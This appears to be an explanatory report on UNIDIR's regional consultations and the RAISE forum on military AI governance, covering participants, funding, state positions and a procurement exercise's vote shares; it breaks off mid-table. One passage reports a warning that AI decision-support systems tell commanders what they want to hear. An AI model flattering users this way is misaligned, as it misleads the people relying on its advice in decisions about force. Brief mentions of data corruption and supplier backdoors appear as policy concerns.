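# UNIDIR's Regional and Multistakeholder Dialogues on Military AI

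## The meetings, their conveners and their participants

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN system, based in Geneva, that studies disarmament and international security. Most of its money comes from voluntary contributions. Since 2024 it has taken part in meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss how armed forces use artificial intelligence and what limits should apply. These include ten regional consultations, five in 2024 and five in 2025, which governments convened and UNIDIR wrote up. They also include the meetings of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), a forum that UNIDIR launched with Microsoft. No single series is called the "UNIDIR dialogues". Both the consultations and RAISE are "multistakeholder", meaning they admit companies, researchers, civil society and international organisations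 as well as states.

The regional consultations grew out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments hold outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Before the second and third summits, the organisers held a separate meeting for the states of each region. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security, also took up military AI in late 2024. By the 2025 round of consultations, states with few diplomats therefore had two processes to follow.

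Much of the public argument about military AI concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. States discuss LAWS in a separate process, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UNIDIR calls them "a very specific subset of military AI" in its account of its 2025 conference. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, from December 2024, covers much more than LAWS. *Benchmark I*, a UNIDIR report on governance (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), lists command and control, intelligence, logistics, training, cyber operations and decision support, meaning software that analyses data and advises commanders.

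Autonomous weapons are not quite a subset of military AI. Most military AI is not a weapon, and a weapon can be highly autonomous without AI. Afina and Mannsperger describe the Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch naval vessels that targets incoming missiles and works largely on its own. It runs on an optimisation algorithm and contains no AI.

The outer limits of military AI are harder to define. Participants in the 2025 consultations asked whether an army's use of ordinary cloud services or office software counts, and whether trade that finances military technology does. In parts of Latin America, the armed forces build airports and have no neighbouring army to fight. Some participants suggested borrowing from the International Criminal Court, which gives more weight to what a person or body does than to its formal label. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, left the question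 open and gave "AI in the military domain" the widest possible scope.

### Two rounds of regional consultations

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher, attended all ten meetings and drafted the institute's report on each round. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first round, and Spain, as host of the coming summit, joined them for the second. The table combines details from *The Global Prism* with the 2024 details from Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*.

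| Date | Place | Region | Host or co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2024 | Singapore | Asia | Singapore |
| 23 May 2024 | Istanbul | South East Europe, Middle East, South Caucasus, Central Asia | Türkiye |
| 30 May 2024 | Online | Europe and North America | No regional co-host |
| 6 June 2024 | Nairobi | Africa | Kenya |
| 14 June 2024 | Santiago | Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile and Costa Rica |
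| 20–21 May 2025 | Seoul | Asia-Pacific | South Korea |
| 5 June 2025 | Geneva and online | Europe and North America | France |
| 17–18 June 2025 | Islamabad | West Asia and the Middle East | Pakistan |
| 27–28 August 2025 | Nairobi | Africa | Kenya |
| 8–9 December 2025 | New York and online | Latin America and the Caribbean | Spain, South Korea, the Netherlands |

UNIDIR played a small part in the 2024 round. Afina names fourteen organisations that attended alongside states, including UNIDIR, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Organization of Turkic States and Kenya's National Defence University. Local institutions helped organise the meetings: a school of international studies in Singapore, the defence universities of Türkiye and Kenya, and the law faculty of the University of Chile.

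The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in conflicts, ran a one-day forecasting exercise before each of the four in-person meetings. Participants worked through situations such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad, or making a military decision under high tension and with little time. In Santiago, where the agenda included policing, they also discussed a law-enforcement tool trained on public databases and synthetic data. The day after each exercise, states exchanged national views using prepared questions about obstacles to regional cooperation, how international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) applies to military AI, and what governments should do next.

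In 2025 UNIDIR took a more prominent role as "knowledge partner", facilitating the plenary sessions and the smaller breakout groups. The agenda covered national policies, a look back at the first two summits, and hopes for the third. At the request of participants in the 2024 round, UNIDIR also added a tabletop exercise, in which states, companies and researchers worked through a fictional case of buying and using military AI.

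After each of the meetings in Seoul, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, UNIDIR also led a one-day round table for the region's companies, academics and civil society groups. State representatives could sit in. In Geneva, the organisers instead opened parts of the single-day meeting to non-state participants, so Europeans and North Americans outside government had less time than their counterparts elsewhere.

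These changes gave UNIDIR several overlapping roles. UNIDIR says that it designed and delivered the 2025 consultations and that it has advised each successive REAIM host, beginning well before 2023. It also wrote the account of what participants thought of REAIM. That account, Afina's report, devotes several pages to complaints about the initiative, which is some evidence that it is not a whitewash. But there is no account by another author to compare it with, and Afina attributes most views to "a few states" or "a number of participants", so readers usually cannot tell how many governments held an opinion.

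Comparing a region across the two years takes some care because the organisers changed the regional groupings. The 2024 Istanbul meeting covered South East Europe and Central Asia, while the closest equivalent in 2025, held in Islamabad, covered West Asia and the Middle East. In both years the Latin American and Caribbean meeting had a broader scope than the others, including law enforcement, border security and organised crime. The last consultation of 2024 ended twelve weeks before the Seoul summit, while the last one of 2025 ended eight weeks before the A Coruña summit, with the holidays in between.

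No third round appears to have taken place or been announced in 2026. Participants in the 2025 round clearly expected one, since they asked the organisers to invite regional bodies to future consultations. *Pathways to Action* (2026), the REAIM summit's outcome document, attributes the initiative's value to its multistakeholder character and its ability to draw on expertise, including regional expertise.

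### RAISE and its conferences

RAISE began in March 2024 with a meeting at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Afina and Persi Paoli, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, give its two aims as reviewing the state of AI in security and defence and finding areas where specific guidance would help. (Giacomo Persi Paoli heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which runs all of this work.) The participants settled on six priority areas:

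- building a knowledge base, so that people from different countries and professions know what the others mean by words such as "autonomy" and "control";
- trust-building, which covers trust among states, trust in the technology, and trust in the people who develop it and the commanders who decide to use it;
- the human element, or what people must still do and decide when a system uses AI;
- data practices, meaning how developers and armed forces obtain and govern the data behind these systems;
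- life cycle management, from design and testing to use and after;
- destabilisation, the ways in which AI could upset the security of states and societies.

In the brief's discussion of the knowledge base, Afina and Persi Paoli argue that universal definitions are unattainable and that endless disagreement over them can stall progress, which they say happened in the early years of the UN's expert group on LAWS. They therefore propose a "living" lexicon that records how different states and agencies use each term, and a taxonomy of risks built the same way.

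The public membership list on UNIDIR's *RAISE* page names 26 people. Two work for UNIDIR and two for Microsoft. Other companies represented include Hitachi America and two smaller firms, Advai and Cassi AI. The list also includes one official each from the defence ministries of Singapore and Kenya and the Dutch foreign ministry, as well as scholars from China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Most of the rest come from universities, think tanks and international organisations. No group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons is on the list, though some members have chosen not to appear on it.

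The most public part of RAISE is a yearly conference, held online and at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Nearly 500 people took part in the first, on 27–28 March 2025, and more than 50 experts spoke. The programme on UNIDIR's page *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* follows the six priority areas almost one by one. Under destabilisation, for instance, an adviser to Denmark's tech ambassador spoke about autonomous drones in cities. Under life cycle management, an official from the Philippines explained how digital forensics could help establish what an AI system had done on the battlefield. Ambassadors from China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea shared a panel in the session on trust-building.

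UNIDIR published the written results more than a year later, in the run-up to the next conference, as three reports: *Benchmark I* on governance, *Benchmark II* on technology and *Benchmark III* on use cases. The governance report is more specific than such reports usually are. Its section on the Netherlands, for example, puts data governance at roughly 80 per cent of the effort needed to get an AI system working.

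The second conference, on 18–19 June 2026, was organised around four themes instead of the six areas. According to the agenda of UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026*, these were the basics of the technology, its applications and integration, the perspectives of different stakeholders, and reflections on the present and future. Companies had a larger role than at the first conference. Palantir, the American data-analysis firm, demonstrated "building blocks" for AI governance, and speakers from Microsoft and the defence companies Helsing and Kongsberg discussed how international norms reach industry. A Russian and a Chinese diplomat spoke in the closing panels. UNIDIR scheduled the event directly after three days of informal UN exchanges on military AI, also in Geneva, so delegates could stay on for it.

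UNIDIR says that the 2026 edition "reached over 320,000 people worldwide". This figure must refer to audience reach, presumably online, so it is not comparable with the 500 participants of the year before.

### The MAPS Dialogues

The Military AI, Peace & Security (MAPS) Dialogues, which are easy to confuse with UNIDIR's dialogues, belong to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a part of the UN Secretariat that is separate from UNIDIR. South Korea funds them. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* records two public webinars in March 2025, with 205 and 187 attendees, and a closed meeting of 33 delegates in July. About half of the webinar audience came from UN member states.

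The series continued in 2026. Richard (2026) reports in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* that more than 160 people joined a webinar on 7 May about the words that technical and policy people use differently, a topic very close to RAISE's first priority area. One panellist there reasonably wanted forums to connect existing conversations instead of starting parallel ones that explain the same terms again. The UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD) also has its own series, described in its *Regional Briefings on Information and Communications Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*. Ulysse Richard, the UNODA official who moderated the May webinar, also spoke at UNIDIR's conference six weeks later.

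### Who chooses the participants, and who pays

The governments that host a regional consultation decide whom to invite. At the 2025 meetings, a few states asked for an explanation of how the hosts choose the members of each regional group and draw up the summit invitations. Others noted that certain states were absent. Afina does not name the absent states or report an answer from the hosts.

Many participants also felt that the organisers had left defence officials out of the discussions. Responsibility for this is harder to assign, because each invited government chooses its own delegates and their seniority. Some governments reported that parallel invitations to different ministries had caused disputes at home. States also disagreed on the remedy. A few thought certain topics were too sensitive for anyone but defence officials, while others wanted to keep the professions mixed, and some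 praised REAIM for already bringing foreign and defence ministries together.

Another complaint was that REAIM is Western-led, which made some participants suspect double standards. The range of hosts weakens this complaint somewhat. Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya, Chile, Costa Rica and Pakistan have all co-hosted consultations, Kenya twice, and South Korea has been a convener throughout. But co-hosting a regional meeting is a smaller role than running the summit or drafting its text. In 2025 the Latin American and Caribbean meeting had no regional host, and the three convening governments held it in New York. The location may have been convenient, since nearly every state has a UN mission there, and delegates could also join online, but the arrangement compares poorly with the previous year's meeting in Santiago.

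States also mentioned the reliance on English and problems getting visas to attend the summits. Regional meetings partly solve the visa problem but do less about the reliance on English.

Anyone may register for UNIDIR's yearly conference, and UNIDIR fills most of the programme from an open call for proposals. The call for the *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* offered a paid trip to Geneva to whoever wrote the best proposal on each theme. UNIDIR also drew on the proposals for a set of preparatory webinars, *Road to AISE26*. RAISE's public page gives an email address for would-be contributors but no criteria for membership.

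UNIDIR describes RAISE as neutral, trusted and independent. The presence of Chinese and Russian participants supports the claim, as few forums on military technology currently include both. American academics and companies are well represented, but neither conference agenda lists an American diplomat.

UNIDIR's neutrality also depends on its funding. The institute reports on its *Funding and support* page that it received 12 million US dollars from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It puts its funding needs at 16.9 million dollars, of which the UN's regular budget covers only a modest share. This range of donors makes it difficult for any one bloc to pressure the institute as a whole. The Security and Technology Programme has a narrower group of funders. In her report on the 2025 round, Afina credits Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands,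 Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft with supporting the programme, on top of UNIDIR's core funds. South Korea and Spain, two of the three governments that convened the round, paid for the study. South Korea has also supported RAISE, so it has helped fund every series described here except the Asia-Pacific briefings.

Microsoft is the only company among the programme's named donors. It is also UNIDIR's partner in RAISE and co-hosted a session with UNIDIR at the Seoul summit, and one of its directors, Michael Karimian, spoke at both conferences. Afina thanks Karimian, without naming his employer, among those who supported the 2025 consultations or reviewed her report. Microsoft sells cloud services to armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in the rules under discussion.

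UNIDIR makes a general case for working with companies. Afina and Persi Paoli point out that much of the research and investment in this field lies in the private sector, and they expect companies that take part to gain the trust of policymakers and shareholders. Gosia Loj, the deputy head of the programme, called engagement with the tech community "absolutely indispensable", according to UN News' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025). These are good reasons to include companies, but weaker reasons for one supplier to be the founding partner of a forum that presents itself as neutral. A wider group of corporate donors would help. Before the June conference, UNIDIR (2026) appealed for more donors, setting no minimum sum and offering to show each donor's logo on the event page.

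The worry about suppliers has come up in the UN's own discussions. Richard reports that several panellists at the MAPS webinar in May 2026 said the companies that build and sell military AI increasingly drive the conversation about how to verify it. They were discussing testing, not RAISE, but the remedy they asked for, technical assessors independent of the seller, is relevant to both.

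## What states, companies and researchers said

Almost everything publicly known about what participants said at the ten consultations comes from Afina's two reports. Colleagues and outside experts reviewed her drafts, but neither report includes a transcript, and she attributes few of the views to named governments. One exception is a passage on Latin America that names Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica.

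A summary of this kind is good evidence that someone in a region held a view and gave certain reasons for it, but poor evidence of how common the view was. Readers also cannot tell whether the silent delegations agreed, or whether a government would take the same position in a formal negotiation. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), a note from the Singapore school that helped organise the Asian meeting, reports that officials from 15 countries attended, so "some states" at that meeting can mean no more than 15.

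The choice of participants also affects the views expressed, because governments that accept an invitation to a regional, multistakeholder meeting on "responsible" AI are likely to approve of regional dialogue, outside expertise and the "responsible" framing.

The best check on Afina's account is the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), in which the Secretary-General summarised governments' written views and printed their replies under their names. It contains the same disputes over a treaty and the role of companies, which is a good reason to trust Afina on the range of opinion. But Egypt is the only African state among the 31 whose replies are in the document. UNIDIR's consultations reached governments that did not submit written views, and a commentary from RSIS (2025) called this inclusiveness perhaps their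 most important feature.

### Agreement and disagreement in 2024

Afina found six subjects on which states in most or all regions broadly agreed in 2024. She calls the agreement "nuanced", and on some subjects it was fairly limited.

| What states agreed on | Where they differed |
|---|---|
| AI offers armed forces real opportunities if they use it responsibly | States had no common definition of "responsible" |
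| Military AI must comply with international law and ethics | Latin American and Caribbean states stressed the law's purpose of protecting civilians; other regions tended to ask what it permits |
| Human judgement and training keep people accountable | Some states thought a human in the loop impractical for tasks such as cyber defence |
| Companies, researchers and civil society should contribute | Some states would admit them to formal deliberations; others would only have them help carry out the rules |
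| Regions need their own dialogue | African states wanted a common continental position; NATO members already had an alliance strategy |
| States need more training and technical capacity | Some had centres of excellence; others could not yet pay for them |

The agreement on law has proved the strongest. In December 2024 the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. But six months later the Secretary-General noted that important questions remained about how it applies.

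Some states in Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia wanted developers to consider whether building systems to support a war effort could count as direct participation in hostilities and so make them lawful targets. Under humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The states doubted that smaller firms had anyone on staff who could answer this question.

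Afina's five points of disagreement are local security conditions, legal and regulatory traditions, the ranking of risks, resources, and the outcome that states want. Much of the disagreement reflects states' circumstances. In Asia, for example, maritime security dominated. Ships and drones easily lose their communication links on the high seas, so states there want vessels that can operate autonomously. They also insisted on acceptance tests to show that imported systems can cope with local conditions. African states disagreed about AI in nuclear command systems, which some saw as an existential risk and others as having little relevance to the continent. Some armed forces have a team for AI alone, while in many others the same staff handle every emerging technology.

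### Non-state armed groups

Afina's best example of how circumstances shape legal views concerns non-state armed groups, such as insurgents. Participants at every consultation discussed the danger that these groups would acquire AI. It was a persistent concern in three regions, and each approached it differently.

African states approached military AI through human rights. Afina cites a Geneva Academy estimate of more than 30 armed conflicts on the continent that are not between states. Humanitarian law applies in those conflicts, but human rights law also covers policing and counter-terrorism outside armed conflict, and it generally gives individuals more protection. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights adds a right to national and international peace and security, which Afina traces to post-colonial experience. Under this approach, military AI's effects on trade, livelihoods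 and discrimination matter as well as conduct on the battlefield.

States from South East Europe to Central Asia accepted that humanitarian law applies once fighting is serious enough to count as an armed conflict. But they doubted whether anyone could enforce it against armed groups, since this takes political will, money and access to the places where the evidence is. They had a similar worry about suppliers, because if a system malfunctions and nobody can explain why, it may be impossible to establish who is responsible. They wanted more research on "grey zone" operations, such as cyberattacks, that fall between war and peace, and on compensation for civilian victims.

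For most Latin American and Caribbean states, the main threat is organised crime, and fighting it counts as law enforcement. The central rule is therefore the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing in peacetime as well as war. Small Caribbean states have also consented to anti-crime operations by larger powers, which often use AI, but they learn too little about the systems to hold the intervening state to account.

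The choice of law affects when lethal force is lawful. Soldiers in an armed conflict may attack an enemy fighter because he is a fighter, whereas police may use lethal force only when they cannot protect life in any other way. A targeting system that is lawful to use against an insurgent could therefore be unlawful to use against a gang member, even if it identified both correctly.

It also makes it harder to say where the "military domain" ends. Some states regard operations against organised crime as military and others as policing, so an agreement on military AI could cover a surveillance drone in one country but not the same drone in another. Participants in the 2025 round tables gave Afina more examples, including armies that support the police during political crises and defence forces that prevent illegal fishing. Her broad use of the term works for a research report, but negotiators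 would have to decide what it covers, and leaving out policing would exclude the uses of AI that matter most to much of Latin America.

### A treaty or something less

The hardest disagreement in 2024 was about the goal. Some states wanted a new treaty on military AI. Others wanted to deal with LAWS first, since states had already worked on them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Others thought existing international law was sufficient, and some saw a use for non-binding rules, such as a code of conduct.

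There is precedent for starting with LAWS. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers long approached military AI through autonomous weapons and have paid growing attention to the wider subject only since 2023. But some states wanted a new protocol to the Convention, while others objected to its limited membership and wanted a scope broader than LAWS. Governments repeated this disagreement in later submissions to the United Nations, where some called the Convention's expert group the best forum for military AI as a whole and others thought its mandate and membership ruled it out.

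Preferences varied by region, and few regions were united. African states generally prioritised a regional instrument, with a general international framework above it and detailed national policies below. States from South East Europe to Central Asia mostly accepted the need for some kind of regulation, by treaty or code. In Latin America, Brazil, Chile and Mexico emphasised legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica, which has no army, emphasised a political process leading to new norms. Other states in the region wanted regulation but feared that prohibitions would limit what they could do against armed groups that already use AI.

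In Asia, some states wanted to prohibit certain uses of military AI, such as those with highly destructive capabilities, because of their humanitarian impact. They wanted to allow uses meant only to "neutralize" an adversary. Other states preferred to judge case by case.

States were most divided in Europe and North America. Those that favoured binding rules took inspiration from the European Union's AI Act, although it exempts purely military systems. Others feared that overregulation would hamper innovation, and they opposed a treaty or any document that might lead to one.

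Afina argues that such differences are "not inherently harmful" to an aligned international approach and that some are desirable, provided that states understand each other's reasons and coordinate internationally. The argument is convincing for local priorities. An African regional instrument does not stop Asian states from testing autonomous vessels, and both could fit under one general text. Latin American states can put human rights first without asking other states to do the same.

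On the treaty, a state that wants binding rules and a state that rejects any step towards them cannot both get their way, however well they understand each other. Non-binding principles may not work as a compromise, because one view in the United Nations summary is that they could later form the basis of legal commitments, which is what opponents of a treaty fear. Deadlock favours the states that want no new law, since none is made without an agreement.

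The summary also includes a disagreement that is missing from Afina's 2024 report. Afina writes that all the states present agreed that responsible development and use of military AI is important. But several governments told the UN that they oppose the concept of norms for "responsible" development and use because it lacks consensus. Governments with this view may have chosen not to attend meetings held under that name, or may not have been invited.

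The dispute over binding law has since held up the talks on LAWS. After opposition from the United States and Russia, they ended in November 2026 with a watered-down agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A month earlier, the UN was launching an initiative on military AI more broadly (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The same question is likely to come up there.

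### What the 2025 round added

By 2025, states were more interested in applying existing principles than in agreeing new ones. They asked, for instance, when a human must take part in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, and whether pressing a button counts as taking part. One state said it had set up a unit in its armed forces to make sure that military AI complies with humanitarian law, and another said it had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Participants referred to national AI strategies in at least eight countries, including Ghana, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Viet Nam, though some are general strategies that may also apply to the armed forces.

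Afina presents this move "from principles to operationalization" as the central conclusion of the round. The format probably explains part of the move, since the organisers asked states to report on national policies and UNIDIR ran an exercise on buying and using AI. But interest in practical guidance came up in every part of the meetings, including the sessions on REAIM's future, so the format is unlikely to explain all of it.

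The larger role given to industry is perhaps the biggest change. In 2024, states acknowledged that companies mattered and argued about whether to admit them to formal deliberations. A year later, they treated companies' choices about design, data, testing and maintenance as decisive. Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad rather than build it. They worried that foreign developers had trained the systems on foreign data, and that suppliers or supply chains might fail after the sale. They also wanted sellers to share knowledge as well as the product.

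A significant number of states in the 2025 round were concerned about preserving national sovereignty. Governments made a similar point to the United Nations. Many wanted industry in the discussions, but according to the summary, decisions should remain with states alone.

Several states in different regions made it a national priority to address the risks of artificial general intelligence and of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These states offered few specific measures, but participants in the round tables discussed kill switches, alerts that tell operators when a system departs from its expected performance, and designs that "fail gracefully" by shutting down safely, as consumer devices do when they overheat. They distinguished graceful failure from self-destruct mechanisms, which keep a captured drone's data from an enemy but do not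 protect bystanders.

Nuclear escalation had come up in 2024, but states now described a more specific risk, that AI decision-support systems could speed up a conventional conflict until it turned nuclear. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions would not remove this risk, because it does not depend on AI controlling nuclear weapons. The concern was especially strong at the West Asian and Middle Eastern consultation, which Pakistan hosted in June 2025, a month after its armed clash with India. Some round-table participants said that recent escalation in South Asia had already demonstrated the risk and that AI had helped accelerate it, but Afina does not report which systems they meant.

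The round tables also discussed the risk that an adversary could corrupt the data behind an early-warning system through an undetected cyber operation before anyone switched the system on. As a first step, participants suggested building on the November 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear-armed states could join the statement.

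### Whether greater lethality is an "opportunity"

The most basic dispute in 2025 was over what "responsible" means. The opportunities that states listed for responsible AI included combat support and the integration of AI into weapons. A number of states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected. They welcomed AI for logistics, recruitment, humanitarian support, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians, but argued that calling greater lethality an opportunity contradicts the idea of responsibility and the aim of promoting peace. Some other states held that the nature of modern warfare makes adopting AI a "responsible" imperative, provided that armed forces respect international law.

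States that favour adoption take responsibility to mean that armed forces fight lawfully, under human command and with tested systems. The objectors think it also covers how much killing the technology makes possible. Better testing cannot settle this disagreement, since the objectors could oppose a perfectly reliable weapon because of how well it works.

In support of adoption, participants in the 2025 round suggested that computer vision could help soldiers tell civilians from combatants, and that faster data analysis could help commanders judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Armies using such software might then kill more fighters and fewer civilians. Participants said this would depend on the systems reliably supporting legal compliance, as well as working as designed. It also depends on restraint, since an army that finds targets faster may strike more of them.

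Latin American states do not all take the same position on military AI. In its reply to the United Nations, Argentina calls for a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses and describes the non-lethal ones as legitimate and valuable, which is close to the objectors' position. But it also warns against general or premature regulation that would limit defensive technologies. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because Argentina counts support for processing intelligence as non-lethal, and armies use intelligence to choose targets.

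### Where the round tables differed from states

The non-state round tables discussed many of the same issues as the meetings of states. The comparison is imprecise, because officials could attend the round tables and Afina sometimes attributes round-table views to "delegations", but the emphasis differed visibly on three subjects.

States discussed company responsibility mostly as customers, asking what a supplier should disclose, maintain and answer for. Round-table participants were more concerned with companies' responsibilities to people other than their customers. They pointed out that private firms have no authoritative framework for applying international law and the principles of responsible AI. Large technology companies often have some policy on privacy and responsible use, but specialised defence companies may have none. Participants called for a global framework of corporate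 responsibility and suggested learning from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and industry's role in agreements such as the Arms Trade Treaty. Some participants in the European and North American meeting also disputed that regulation slows innovation, an argument some of the region's governments had made against binding rules a year earlier.

According to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), Karimian of Microsoft argued at a public RAISE session in June 2025 that companies are well placed to spot risks early. Karimian also argued that they have obligations under the Guiding Principles, which are not legally binding, to prevent the use of their products for human rights abuses. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that companies would open up their algorithms, because they protect their core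 technology as intellectual property. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted developers to build in legal requirements from the start and said buyers could enforce them through procurement.

An Egyptian judge in the audience asked who is responsible when companies in rich countries make systems that harm people in poor ones. The panellists answered that everyone shares the responsibility, which is hard to dispute but does little to help a victim get compensation.

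"Dual-use" technology has both civilian and military uses. States worried chiefly that armed groups would obtain it. Participants also discussed whether dual use is a property of the system or depends on how it is used. Computer vision, for example, can monitor wildfires or help find targets. If it depends on use, checks at the time of sale are not enough, particularly since companies typically negotiate contracts in peacetime, before any military operation. Participants proposed end-user agreements, technical ways to trace systems after sale, and licences graded by risk. They also discussed contract clauses against selling the same product to an adversary, though companies seeking a larger market have some reason to resist these. They did not want controls to cut off open-source AI, because it gives poorer countries affordable access to the technology.

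Everyone had difficulty with the "human element". States, particularly those in West Asia and the Middle East, wanted a "human-centric approach", but many were still working out what the human element is. Some governments told the United Nations that "meaningful human control" is too poorly defined and could hamper legitimate research. Round-table participants thought that no single requirement would suit every system. Lawyers, engineers and policymakers use the term differently, and a commander being advised on an attack has a different task from an operator overseeing cyber defence. Participants also observed that human involvement does not always improve military action.

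Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval commander who studies AI and information warfare, warned at the RAISE session that AI systems tend to give users the answers they want to hear and that commanders under pressure may accept them, according to Digital Watch. An officer who approves every strike on this basis has very little control, despite being in the loop. Participants in the round tables therefore put great weight on teaching users how systems fail and on designing interfaces with those users in mind. They also wanted more attention to the people these systems affect, since debates about the human element usually focus on the operator.

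## The procurement exercise and how participants voted

In the tabletop exercise at the 2025 consultations, UNIDIR gave each participant three votes to spread over ten safeguards. This made participants choose, whereas a delegate in an ordinary discussion can support legal review, independent testing and quick delivery all at once. The results are the only figures from either round on what participants would put first.

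### The scenario and the ten measures

Participants played the officials of a fictional state in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three AI systems:

- an electronic warfare system, to disrupt the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate on their own, to track goods the enemy is moving illicitly (sea vehicles at the Asia-Pacific meeting, aircraft elsewhere);
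- a decision-support system, to upgrade existing battle-management software and advise commanders, including on the use of force.

UNIDIR set the short deadline because armed forces around the world are trying to buy AI faster. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* covers the same trend and argues that procurement can put responsible AI into practice, but only if states design it to do so. SIPRI also says that "streamlined" procurement may conflict with "responsible" procurement, which has to leave time for steps such as a legal review before use. Some participants in the exercise said that legal compliance must come first even under time pressure, because the law is binding.

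In groups, participants went through ten assurance measures, the conditions that a buyer might set. Each person then voted for three measures per system, and the groups discussed the results. The measures were:

1. **Iterative legal reviews:** a contract clause requires regular checks that the system complies with international law.
2. **Iterative performance reviews:** a clause requires regular checks of precision, usefulness and consistency.
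3. **Independent third-party review:** an outside body regularly audits performance, resilience and robustness.
4. **Complete control of maintenance:** the supplier hands over all maintenance to the buyer, including troubleshooting and retraining the system.
5. **Complete control of decommissioning:** the buyer takes over disposal and data deletion.
6. **Access to all pre-deployment information:** the buyer sees the training data, test methods and laboratory history.
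7. **Digital forensics:** the parties set up ways to investigate what the system did, and divide responsibility among state, supplier and third parties.
8. **Consistent reliability:** the supplier remains responsible for reliability throughout the system's life.
9. **Disclosure of vulnerabilities:** the supplier must report new weaknesses that come to light after the sale.
10. **Supplier backdoor:** the supplier keeps access to systems in use so that it can look for new weaknesses.

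### The vote shares

Attendance varied between meetings, so Afina reports vote shares instead of counts:

Vote share = (votes for one measure ÷ all votes cast in that region for that system) × 100

If votes were spread evenly, each measure would get 10% of them. A measure can get at most 33.3%, if every participant gives it one of their three votes. Multiplying a measure's share by three therefore gives roughly the percentage of participants who chose it.

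Each cell in this table has three shares, in per cent: electronic warfare, then the swarm, then decision support.

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reviews | 13.3 / 9.8 / 17.1 | 14.7 / 6.5 / 17.9 | 23.3 / 15.6 / 16.1 | 12.5 / 25 / 18.5 | 3 / 10.6 / 17.6 |
| 2. Performance reviews | 12.6 / 16.7 / 10.9 | 18.9 / 18.5 / 12.6 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 16.1 | 20.8 / 16.7 / 14.8 | 15.2 / 16.7 / 8.8 |
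| 3. Third-party review | 2.2 / 4.5 / 2.3 | 0 / 0 / 1.1 | 13.3 / 3.1 / 16.1 | 8.3 / 0 / 11.1 | 1.5 / 0 / 4.4 |
| 4. Maintenance | 17 / 15.2 / 14.7 | 5.3 / 8.7 / 4.2 | 3.3 / 3.1 / 3.2 | 8.3 / 16.7 / 0 | 13.6 / 12.1 / 14.7 |
| 5. Decommissioning | 2.2 / 3 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 6.5 / 0 | 0 / 6.2 / 0 | 0 / 4.2 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 4.5 / 4.4 |
| 6. Pre-deployment information | 20.7 / 15.2 / 17.1 | 15.8 / 17.4 / 14.7 | 6.7 / 9.4 / 3.2 | 0 / 12.5 / 14.8 | 18.2 / 18.2 / 13.2 |
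| 7. Digital forensics | 3.7 / 6.1 / 7 | 8.4 / 6.5 / 10.5 | 13.3 / 9.4 / 19.4 | 8.3 / 8.3 / 14.8 | 18.2 / 6.1 / 14.7 |
| 8. Reliability | 15.6 / 22.7 / 20.9 | 18.9 / 23.9 / 18.9 | 13.3 / 18.8 / 16.1 | 29.2 / 12.5 / 7.4 | 16.7 / 22.7 / 7.4 |
| 9. Disclosure | 11.1 / 5.3 / 6.2 | 14.7 / 9.8 / 20 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 3.2 | 12.5 / 4.2 / 14.8 | 10.6 / 4.5 / 13.2 |
| 10. Supplier backdoor | 1.5 / 1.5 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 2.2 / 0 | 0 / 3.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.5 / 4.5 / 1.5 |

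### How many people voted

Afina writes that the annex to her report includes the aggregated votes for each region, but it gives only percentages, from which the totals can be worked out at least approximately. For electronic warfare, the nonzero Latin American and Caribbean shares are 8.3, 12.5, 20.8 and 29.2%. These correspond to 2, 3, 5 and 7 votes out of 24, and no smaller total produces all four figures. Each person had three votes, so 24 votes means eight people.

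The same method gives these totals for all five regions:

| Region | Smallest total that fits (electronic warfare) | Approximate number of voters | Effect of one vote on a share |
|---|---|---|---|
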